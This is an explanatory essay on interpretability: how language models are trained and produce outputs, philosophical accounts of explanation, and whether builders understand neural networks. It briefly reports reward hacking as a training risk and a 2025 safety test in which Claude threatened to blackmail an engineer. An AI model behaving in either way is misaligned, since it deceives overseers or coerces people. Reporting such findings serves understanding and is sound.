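# What it means to understand how an AI system produces a specific output

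## How a language model is trained and how it produces one output

Understanding how an AI system produces a specific output means being able to explain why the system gave that output for a particular input. The subject belongs mostly to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what trained systems compute and why they behave as they do. The main case is the large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People largely agree on how such a program works, but they disagree about whether knowing how it was built and trained amounts to understanding its answers.

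In the narrow technical sense, a language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) follows the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" through such a model.

### From text to scores

The model usually receives a system prompt before the user's question. This is a standing instruction from the company running the assistant about how the model should behave. It can be as short as a request for concise and correct answers, or thousands of tokens long, as Claude's is.

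A language model handles text in units called tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. English tokens mostly match whole words, while words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. The German title of one of Einstein's papers, for example, has 12 words and 27 tokens. Each token has an index number in the model's fixed vocabulary. The program replaces that number with a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, which roughly represents the token's meaning.

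These lists then go through the forward pass, one run of the network's fixed arithmetic that turns the text so far into a score for every possible next token. It involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same whatever the user types. (Researchers also say "parameters", a term that also covers a few other trained numbers.) Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. The activations are the numbers that the network computes along the way for one particular input. Because a prompt changes only the activations, a model loses whatever it picked up during a conversation when the conversation ends, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

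The arithmetic runs in layers, one after another. In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, each layer has two parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the division of labour. The attention part moves information between positions in the text: for each token it computes a set of proportions, adding up to one, that fix how much to take from each position it can draw on. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its result to a running total, so that for every position

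numbers after a layer = numbers before it + attention's addition + MLP's addition.

The final numbers equal the original embeddings plus everything the layers added, so it is possible, in principle, to ask how much any one part contributed. But there are many numbers to examine. Jurafsky and Martin print 29 index numbers, one per token, for the Darwin question with its short system prompt. At 1,024 numbers per token, the running total alone contains nearly 30,000 numbers after each layer, not counting the calculations inside the layers.

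### From scores to a word

The network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary from the final numbers at the last position. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, and after the Darwin question "Charles" scored 2, "The" scored 1 and "Darwin" scored 0. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. Here the powers are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is about 11.11, and the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

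The program could choose the most probable token every time, and the same model would then always give the same answer to the same text. Jurafsky and Martin report that in practice this produces generic and repetitive prose, so most systems draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Operators adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, which changes the candidates' probabilities but not their order. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Charles" rises from 67% to about 87%, and at 2 it falls to about 51%.

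After drawing a token, the program adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If it drew "Charles", the next forward pass will very likely give "Darwin" the highest probability. If it drew "The", the answer has to be worded differently, perhaps as "The author was Charles Darwin". The program repeats this process until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

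So chance enters at every token, and each token drawn becomes part of the input for the next. This is partly why two people who ask the same question can get differently worded answers from identical weights. Outputs can also be very long, because many recent models write out pages of working before they reply. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that responses averaged 14,628 tokens while the Allen Institute for AI, a US research non-profit, was training its Olmo 3 models to work this way. A response of that length takes nearly 15,000 forward passes. Agents, which are models that can run searches or call other programs, use the same loop, and what they write can include actions.

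### What training changes

Before training the weights are random. No researcher knows how to pick good values in advance, so developers let an automatic procedure find them.

The first and longest stage is pretraining. The developer runs the network on a stretch of existing text and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. In the three-token example, the loss is 0.41 if the next token was "Charles", 1.41 if it was "The" and 2.41 if it was "Darwin". Gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each weight would have lowered the loss, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. The developer repeats this process with more text. The pretraining mixture for Olmo 3 contained 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other material.

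A pretrained model continues the text it is given, and the continuation is often not an answer. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Developers address this in post-training, which covers everything after the first pass over general text. They begin by fine-tuning the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each paired with a suitable response. The computation is the same as in pretraining, except that the loss counts only the tokens of the response.

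Later stages tend to rely on comparisons and scores. In preference training, the developer supplies two answers to one prompt and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. The better answer can still be bad. In one published pair about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred answer wrongly states that all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies in the US. The pairs also don't have to be judged individually. For one Olmo 3 dataset, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model, assuming that the larger model would generally do better.

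In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. For mathematics problems, Olmo 3's reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. For open-ended chat, a second language model scored each answer between 0 and 1. The training procedure then compares several attempts at the same problem. If the model makes eight attempts and two are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The procedure makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, there is no difference to learn from, and Olmo 3's developers dropped such groups.

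Every token in an attempt gets the same difference. If an attempt reaches the right answer despite a pointless detour or two mistakes that cancel out, those parts get as much credit as the sound ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that was trained by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, with no example answers in between. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a set format, and the researchers deliberately placed no constraint on the reasoning. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait". Post-training included no examples of this behavior, although the pretraining text may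 well have.

R1-Zero is an extreme case, and developers do shape the reasoning that some models write. R1-Zero's written reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, the finished product, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and rewards from models trained on preference and safety judgements. It used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round of training, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the developers meant to reward.

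In pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, developers choose the data, the scoring rule and the procedure for adjusting weights, but they don't specify the internal steps the model uses to reach an answer. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Even a worked example that the model must imitate line by line specifies only text. The loss depends on the network's output probabilities, so any weights that produce the same probabilities get the same loss, and gradient descent determines how the layers compute them.

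### What people can inspect

A developer with full access can read the code, every weight, the training data, the logs of the training runs and any checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The network doesn't keep its activations after use, but anyone who has the weights and the full text of an exchange can run the network on that text again and record them. Researchers can also overwrite an activation mid-run or edit a weight and see what happens to the output. Still, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* says of these records, the numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

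Outsiders see anything from almost all of this to almost none of it, depending on what the developer has released.

| | Developer | Outsider, fully open model | Outsider, open-weight model | Outsider, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Full prompt | yes | yes | yes | own part; the system prompt only if published |
| Weights and activations | yes | yes | yes | no |
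| Training code and data | yes | yes | little or none | no |
| Checkpoints and training logs | yes, if kept | often | seldom | no |

The two middle columns are easy to confuse because people often call both kinds of model "open". *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, covers 41 selected model releases and counts 27 as open-weight and 14 as open in the fuller sense. New examples of the fuller kind keep appearing. The Olmo 3 release includes the data, code, checkpoints and training logs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) makes all its training datasets available for download, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with checkpoints from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. These models are fairly small. Olmo 3's larger version has 32 billion parameters, while the biggest language models have many trillions, according to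 Jurafsky and Martin. An outsider who wants to connect an answer with the data behind it will therefore usually have to study a model much smaller than the ones most people use.

### Four questions about one answer

Suppose a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the assistant correctly replies "Charles Darwin". Even for an answer this ordinary, "Why did it say that?" can mean at least four things.

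Why a model gave a particular answer can be a question about the prompt. If we replace the title with *The Dream of the Red Chamber*, a good model will name Cao Xueqin instead of Darwin. If we delete the instruction to be concise, the reply may become a paragraph that still names Darwin. The title explains who the answer names, and the instruction may explain its length.

Or the user may want to know the internal steps by which activations in the network led from the title to a high score for "Charles". An early layer may have combined the title's words into a single item and a later one supplied the author's name, or the network may have relied on a looser association between "Species" and a name that often appears near it. Both routes would produce the same two words, so the user cannot tell from the answer which one the network took.

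A third reading places the cause in training. The pretraining text of any large model contains many pages about Darwin, along with lists of questions and answers in the same form. Fine-tuning added questions about other books and their authors, and preference training may have favoured short replies. Finding the training cause means finding which of these the answer depended on, that is, whether the model would still answer "Charles Darwin" if it were retrained without some of them.

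Finally, someone may ask what would prevent the model from giving this answer. An operator could forbid the name in the system prompt, researchers could alter the activations or the weights, and the developer could retrain the model without the relevant text. The crudest method is to exclude the token "Charles" from sampling. In the three-token example, "The" would then have a probability of about 73% and "Darwin" 27%, and the model could still name the same author after either token.

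## What counts as explaining one output

Any answer a language model gives has many causes. When an assistant names Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*, the causes include the data centre's electricity, the user's typing in English and the presence of the token "Charles" in the vocabulary. Someone who asked why the assistant gave that answer would probably not accept any of these as an explanation. Philosophers of science have worked for decades on what separates an explanation from a true statement about causes, and some interpretability researchers now judge their results by standards from that work.

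### Why this answer and not another

Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but people normally mention only the spark. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that which cause explains an event depends on what the questioner compares the event with. A farmer in India may explain a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization cites the government's failure to store food. The farmer is asking why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, and the official is asking why it happened in India rather than in other countries. Lipton calls the alternative in such a question the foil.

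The foil matters just as much for a language model. Suppose a user types "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the model continues with "Austin". If the foil is Houston, the word "Dallas" doesn't explain the choice, because Houston is in Texas too, and the word "capital" probably made the difference. If the foil is Sacramento, "Dallas" explains the choice rather than "capital", because Sacramento is also a state capital.

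Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher, held that every why-question has this structure, even when the questioner names no foil. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* repeats his example of someone who asks why Adam ate the apple, and who might mean "rather than throwing it away". Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* reviews the dispute over this claim and cites the objection that a person may want to know what makes burning copper green without wondering why the flame isn't red. Shan concludes that neither side has proved its case. Naming a foil is still useful in practice, because it settles which facts would count as an answer.

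Lipton proposes answering a question with a foil by finding a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this if Oxford sent none. His friends at Monash do not, because he had friends at Oxford as well. But some contrasts have no separate histories to compare, as Sober points out in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. A heavy bias towards heads explains why a coin landed heads rather than tails, although either result would have come from the same toss. A language model is like the coin, since one forward pass scores both "Austin" and "Houston". An explanation has to identify what raised one score above the other, which excludes anything that raised both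 equally.

### What would change the answer

One way to find out what raised a score is to change something and run the model again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes the philosopher James Woodward's general account of causes, which is built on this idea. In his account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability, provided the intervention affects E only through C. Replacing "Dallas" with "Chicago" comes close to meeting this requirement, and a good model should then answer "Springfield". Deleting "the state containing Dallas" is a worse test because it leaves "The capital of is", and the model may change its answer only because that text is ungrammatical.

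On Woodward's account, an explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different. This requirement rules out irrelevant facts. Birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't get pregnant, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either. Most explanations hold only over some range. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until it breaks. Likewise, the rule that a model names the capital of a given city's state might hold for Dallas and Chicago but fail for a small town that the training text rarely mentions.

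Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself. If a patient, Smith, has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, doctors would like to see how Smith's history would have differed without it. They can't, so they compare Smith with someone else. Researchers studying a language model can get much closer to the ideal, because they can run the same weights on the same text as often as they like, changing a single word or activation.

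### Parts, steps and levels

Such an experiment can show that a word mattered without showing how. Similarly, a randomised trial can establish that a drug works but leave its mechanism unknown. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the event. The standard example is the nerve impulse, in which channels in the cell's membrane change the voltage across it by opening and closing.

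Philosophers disagree about how much detail such an explanation needs. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, holds that an early model of the nerve impulse was only a "mechanism sketch" because it gave ion channels a role without specifying how they open. Others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this debate to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and that no one of these levels is the real mechanism any more than the others. They argue that the most useful way to divide up a network also depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

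Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* distinguishes causes that trigger an event from causes that set up the conditions for it. For a language model, the prompt is the trigger and training set up the conditions. So a researcher could describe every internal step between "Dallas" and "Austin" without explaining why the network has those steps rather than others.

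The steps can look very different depending on the level of description. In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels: the task, the algorithm and the implementation. Suppose a chess program captures a rook with its queen. At the task level, the program's task is to win, and taking a rook without losing a piece in return helps. At the algorithm level, the program stores the board as a list of pieces and squares. It tries every legal move, every reply, and so on for four moves, counts the pieces in each resulting position, and picks the move with the best result against the opponent's strongest play. At the implementation level, a processor adds and compares numbers in memory.

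A different algorithm could have produced the same move, for example by looking up the position in a table of old games. The levels also explain different things. If the capture leads the program to lose its queen six moves later, the program's goal of winning cannot explain the mistake, but its algorithm can, because the program looked only four moves ahead.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies Marr's levels to neural networks. At the implementation level, a network consists of matrix multiplications, which are large batches of multiplying and adding, and the hardware that performs them. Researchers know essentially everything about this level formally, but they usually don't know the algorithm.

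### Prediction, understanding and faithfulness

People can predict what a system will do without knowing its algorithm. A developer could train a second network to imitate the first, and the copy might predict the original's answers almost perfectly without showing how the original finds them. Thompson describes a similar complaint in neuroscience. A network trained to classify sounds can predict activity in the brain's auditory regions better than a hand-built model, but critics say that scientists then have two things they don't understand. People can also explain an event that nobody could have predicted. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones never had syphilis, that difference explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis. But Sober notes that only a minority of people with late-stage syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor would not have expected it in Smith.

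The word "understanding" also has several meanings. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) distinguishes explanatory understanding, which is knowing why something happened, from objectual understanding, which is grasping a subject and how its parts connect. People can have objectual understanding of a subject without being able to explain any particular event in it. For example, someone who has learned about tokens, layers and training has some objectual understanding of language models, but may not know why one of them answered "Austin".

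The feeling of understanding is also unreliable. Thompson quotes Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". Researchers therefore distinguish an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it sounds) from its faithfulness (how well it matches the computation that took place).

Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide faithfulness further into two kinds. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, meaning that the activations *s<sub>i</sub>* it implies at each layer *i* are close to the model's actual activations *x<sub>i</sub>*.

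A network that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it may have memorised that "Austin" goes with "Dallas" and "capital". The answer is the same either way, so a researcher has to look inside the network for a step that represents Texas.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, accept the distinction but doubt that layers are the natural places to check, since one meaningful step can spread over several layers. They ask instead that an explanation contain enough information to reconstruct, within a stated margin of error, the behavior of each part it covers. On a more basic question, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has one set of steps for an explanation to match, while Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single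 correct way to divide a network into parts.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that after the Dallas prompt the model gives "Austin" a probability of 90% and "Houston" 3%, and the program happens to draw "Houston". A good account of the network could explain the 3%. The model might give "Houston" that probability because Houston is a large city in the right state and often appears near Dallas in the training text. But this account would have been just as true if the program had drawn "Austin".

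Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1960s. Carl Hempel held that a hypothesis explains an event only if it gives the event a probability above 0.5. Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey thought a hypothesis could explain an event even if it gave the event a low probability. Sober sides with them but adds that a probabilistic account explains why one thing happened rather than another only if it makes the first more probable than the second. If 20% of the balls in an urn are green and the rest are red, this explains why someone drew a green ball rather than a purple one, but not why they drew green rather than red. By this rule, the model's probabilities can explain why the answer was "Houston" rather than "seventeen", but not why it was "Houston" rather than "Austin".

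Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this kind of compromise untenable and argues that if chance events have explanations at all, they have contrastive ones too. On this view, as Sober describes it, a fact is relevant if it changes the odds between the two outcomes. Suppose the user had earlier mentioned a flight to Houston, and that without this remark the probabilities would have been 97% for "Austin" and 0.3% for "Houston". If only those two tokens are counted, the remark raised the chance of "Houston" from about 0.3% to 3.2%. Hitchcock would count the remark as part of an answer to "Why Houston rather than Austin?", and Sober would not, because "Austin" was still far more likely. Both could accept these numbers, and on both views nothing in the network settled which token the program drew.

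In practice the program uses a pseudo-random number generator, so an operator who saved the generator's starting value could replay the draw. The replay would explain why the program picked "Houston", but only by pointing to an arbitrary number that has nothing to do with cities.

Outputs with two sufficient causes are difficult to explain for a different reason. Take the prompt "I live in Dallas, Texas. The capital of my state is". A researcher who deletes "Dallas" still gets "Austin", and so does one who deletes "Texas". These two tests would suggest that neither word caused the answer. Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) concludes that it makes experiments on neural networks systematically miss causes.

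Deleting both words shows that they mattered. Measuring the scores as well as the final answer can also help. Suppose each word adds 6 to the lead of "Austin" over "Houston", and that the two tokens would otherwise have equal scores and are the only candidates. With both words, the lead is 12 and the probability of "Austin" is above 99.99%. Removing one word halves the lead, but the probability only falls to 99.75%. With neither word, it is 50%.

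Scores don't help identify which part of a network caused an output if another part was only a backup. In a common philosophical example, Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's rock arrives. The bottle would have broken without Billy, yet only Billy broke it. Similarly, if one part of a network takes over when another fails, removing the part that produced the output may leave the score unchanged, and removing both will not show which one was responsible. A researcher has to examine the activations from the original run to find out. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* also notes that a cause of a cause is not always a cause of the final effect. A falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder does not save the hiker's life.

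A final example is a full printout of the arithmetic. A model with 405 billion parameters performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so at fifty multiplications to a page, the printout for one token would fill about eight billion pages. Every line would be correct. The printout would even count as explanatorily faithful, because its intermediate steps are the model's own, and anyone with the weights could answer any what-if question by redoing the arithmetic.

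Some philosophers see little wrong with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sober's 1999 argument that lower-level detail never detracts from an explanation and at worst "explains too much". Michael Strevens argues, by contrast, that an explanation should keep only what made a difference to the event. For example, an explanation of why a window broke at all should leave out the details of exactly how it shattered. Many of the numbers in the printout could change slightly without changing "Austin", and the printout doesn't show which ones.

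Thompson cites Lillicrap and Kording's proposal that any meaningful understanding of a network must fit into something a person can take in, such as a textbook. But a short explanation can be uninformative. Gauderis and colleagues note that "a mathematical function" is a valid but trivial description of any component. They propose setting a minimum standard of faithfulness and then preferring the simplest explanation that meets it. This rules out the printout because it is too long and the trivial description because it lacks content.

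### One output or a tendency

Explaining why a model named Houston on one occasion is different from explaining why it names Houston 3% of the time. The 3% rate is a tendency, and explaining it takes evidence from many prompts or many draws. That explanation may not apply to a particular case. For example, preference training might make a model inclined to agree with its users, yet on one occasion the model may agree because the user is right. Generalising from a single case is equally risky. A researcher who has traced one answer about Dallas has not shown that the model handles other cities in the same way.

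Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that research has concentrated too much on single cases. They accept that some methods explain individual decisions well enough. One of these, LIME, fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour to highlight which features mattered for a given decision. But no collection of such results, they argue, shows how the system works as a whole or what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. For safety, people need to know what the system's components do and how they work together, which Kästner and Crook call functional understanding. (Oh and Jin use the same term for almost the opposite, knowing what something is supposed to do without knowing how it does it.)

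CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the important part of the picture would not explain why CLIP relied on the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers later found neurons (single units of the network) that responded to both images and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

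Kästner and Crook's main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team traced a circuit that detects curves. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that carry out one computation. This one has about 50,000 parameters across five layers, but a few sentences are enough to describe it. Simple filters feed into line detectors, which combine with early curve detectors to form full curve detectors. To test this description, one of the researchers built a curve detector with the same structure and set its weights by hand. It responded to images much as the original did.

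These results support Kästner and Crook's claim that knowing the mechanism helps with prediction. To explain why CLIP misread one apple, though, someone would still have to check that those neurons were active for that photograph and that CLIP's answer depended on them. Research on whole systems is also slow and expensive, and Kästner and Crook grant that it might be worth doing only where the stakes are high.

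### A checklist

Anyone judging a proposed explanation of an output can ask:

1. Which output does it explain, and as opposed to what alternative?
2. Does it cover one output or a tendency? If one output, does it explain the token drawn or only the token's probability?
3. Did anyone change the supposed cause, leave everything else alone, and see the output change as the explanation predicts?
4. If the output stayed the same, did anyone look for a second cause that was sufficient by itself?
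5. Do the intermediate steps match the model's own, and for which inputs?
6. Can a person follow the explanation and use it to predict a case that the researchers had not already tried?

An explanation can be useful without passing every test. A user who wants to know which word in a prompt mattered can ignore the intermediate steps. A developer who wants to know how often a model makes a certain mistake has little reason to examine any single sampled output.

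## Whether knowing how a system was built and trained is enough

The developers of a language model know its architecture, its training data and the rule that set its weights, yet many say they don't understand how it works. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) calls such claims "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". It argues that engineers understand neural networks much as they understand other machines, and that people who deny this make a piece of engineering seem mysterious.

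### The case that people already understand neural networks

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers know the structure of a neural network, because they designed and built it.
2. They know what it is for.
3. They know the mathematical function they ask it to approximate, which maps inputs to target outputs.
4. Knowing these things about a mechanism is what understanding it means.
5. So designers understand neural networks.

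For a language model, the structure is the stack of attention and MLP layers, the purpose might be to answer users' questions, and the function takes the text so far and returns probabilities for the next token. Few people dispute that developers know all this. The main disagreement is about whether this knowledge amounts to understanding.

To show that it does, Guest and colleagues start from a single unit of a network. The unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple curve. Statisticians have long used much the same calculation, called logistic regression, for tasks such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan, and nobody calls it a black box. Guest and colleagues ask what changes when there are thousands of units, if people understand one.

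They also deny that surprising behaviour shows a lack of understanding. They argue that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, do things people can't predict or control. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) obeys short equations. Nobody can forecast its swings for long, but physicists don't conclude from this that they have no idea how it works.

Guest and colleagues say that what people don't know is the data the model holds in compressed form. Similarly, a programmer can understand a database program without knowing which records a hospital keeps in it. Guest and colleagues add that "understanding" isn't a technical term in claims that nobody understands AI, and that the industry uses the word to help sell its products by making them seem mysterious.

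Others have made similar arguments. In *Bigger than a Blackbox* (2023), Hill wrote that people find image classifiers puzzling because the parts of the network don't correspond to a dog's wet nose, ears or fur. Hill sees no reason they should, since people may recognise dogs by their gait or the tilt of the head without realising it. *The Black Box Myth*, by Cybernetic Forests, attributes the text that models write to their training data and treats only the precise mechanism as unknown. That is a large concession, because that mechanism is what interpretability researchers are trying to find.

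Guest and colleagues are right that a system can be unpredictable even to people who understand it well. But the double pendulum doesn't support the rest of their argument much. Physicists can say what each part of the pendulum does, and they can explain that its swings are hard to forecast because tiny differences in the starting position grow quickly. When a language model gives a strange answer, its developers usually can't say which parts of the model mattered.

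### The algorithm in between

Critics of the argument accept that developers know the task and the arithmetic, which are the top and bottom of Marr's three levels. They deny that knowing these two levels is enough to know the middle one, the algorithm.

A single unit, which works like a logistic regression, can't detect whether exactly one of two switches is on, because no weighted sum of the two separates those cases from the others. Three units can do it. One responds if at least one switch is on, another only if both are on, and the third only if the first is active and the second is not. Someone who knew only the formula for a unit would still have to work out from the connections what the three do together. With enough units, a network that runs repeatedly, as language models do, can in principle carry out any computation that a laptop can. Training may find only a small part of that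 range, but the formula for one unit doesn't show which part.

Calling the unknown part "data" leads back to the same problem. The pretraining mixture for Olmo 3 contains more than 180 tokens for every parameter in the larger model, so the model can't simply store the text and has to compress it. Suppose a file lists a million correct sums. The most compact way to store it would probably be a short program that adds, and that program could also do sums that were never in the file. To find out what "data" such a model holds, a researcher would have to find out what procedure it uses. To this extent, the two sides may be describing the same gap in knowledge in different words.

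The premise about the target function also may not hold for every prompt. Developers supply target outputs for the training examples or, in reinforcement learning, a way of scoring outputs. They may have specified no target for a prompt unlike any in training, and the model's output then depends on how it generalises.

*Part II* of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that describing a model as doing next-token prediction or matrix multiplication settles a question about its causal mechanisms.

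*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This is a demanding standard, and without the clause about practical goals, people probably wouldn't count as understanding the double pendulum. Still, it gives people a way to test the claim that nobody understands a given network.

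Developers' own statements are close to the critics' position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that June. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying in 2023 that they know the trained network's mathematics exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. In September 2026 Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that developers are much less able to design specific behaviours than they are with traditional software, and are instead "sort of growing it".

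Guest and colleagues could reply that AI companies benefit from an air of mystery, and these statements alone are weak evidence. Specific failures to explain a model's behavior are better evidence. In a 2025 safety test, Anthropic gave Claude access to fictional emails, and the model threatened to blackmail an engineer over a supposed affair. Axios reported that the company couldn't fully explain why, although it had built and trained the model.

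Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the same image as Mallen: "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." This fairly describes the learned algorithm, which nobody writes. It is misleading if it suggests that developers just wait, because they choose the architecture, data and rewards, and change them when they dislike the results. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes neural networks much as Guest and colleagues do, as closed, deterministic systems "that we designed and built ourselves". But Potts takes this as a reason to expect that researchers can come to understand them, probably more easily than biologists can understand living things. Fel, a researcher quoted in the Kempner Institute's *A Beautiful Puzzle*, suggests replacing the image of a black box with a "glass box", in which all the numbers are visible but people don't yet know what they mean.

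### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers can analyse some small networks almost completely, so these networks can be used to test the argument. A common task for them is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, much as hours do on a clock, where eight plus six is 2. This task should favour Guest and colleagues' argument, because developers know the correct output for every possible input, which they don't for a language model.

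Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined small transformers trained on this task and found that they were using trigonometry. On a 12-hour dial, the method would work like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
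2. Add the angles by combining these values, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for sines. The total is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The number 2 is at 60 degrees, so the difference is 0 and the score is 1. The number 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

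The correct answer leads its neighbours by only 0.13. The networks widen this lead by repeating the calculation with different step sizes and adding up the scores. With a second circle at 150 degrees per hour, the correct answer scores 2 and the next-highest answers score 1. The real networks use a prime number instead of 12. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by analysing the weights and activations, and by ablation, which means removing parts of the computation to see what changes.

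They also found that the method changed during training. The networks first memorised the sums in the training data, then gradually developed the trigonometric method, and finally lost the memorised answers. A network can get all the training sums right either by memorising them or by learning to add. The designers knew the structure, the purpose and the target function throughout, but they couldn't tell from these which method a network was using at a given moment.

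*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) showed that even fully trained networks can use different methods. Some use the method above, which the paper calls the Clock, and others use one it calls the Pizza. A Pizza network finds the midpoint between the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 2 and 0 lies in the opposite direction, toward 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on the dial, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on the line from 1 to 7. Lines like this one divide the circle like cuts through a pizza, and the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on.

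This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, which is on every such line. But on a circle with 60 degrees per hour, 5 and 11 land on the same point, so a second copy of the method using that circle can help where the first fails. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect copies in parallel.

Knowing the method lets researchers predict behaviour that they couldn't predict from the task description alone. A Clock network should give "2" the same score for 8 + 6 as for 11 + 3, because both pairs produce the same total angle. A Pizza network's score should be lower for 11 + 3, because those numbers are further apart and their midpoint is nearer the centre. Both networks may answer every sum correctly but differ in which correct answers get the highest scores.

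How developers build a network affects which method it learns. Zhong and colleagues saw sharp switches between the two methods as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. But they discovered this by examining trained networks, and neither method appears in the training code. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes the Pizza as unfamiliar but interpretable, which partly answers Hill's complaint about people looking for familiar concepts. Once researchers had found the method, they could understand it even though no person would normally use it.

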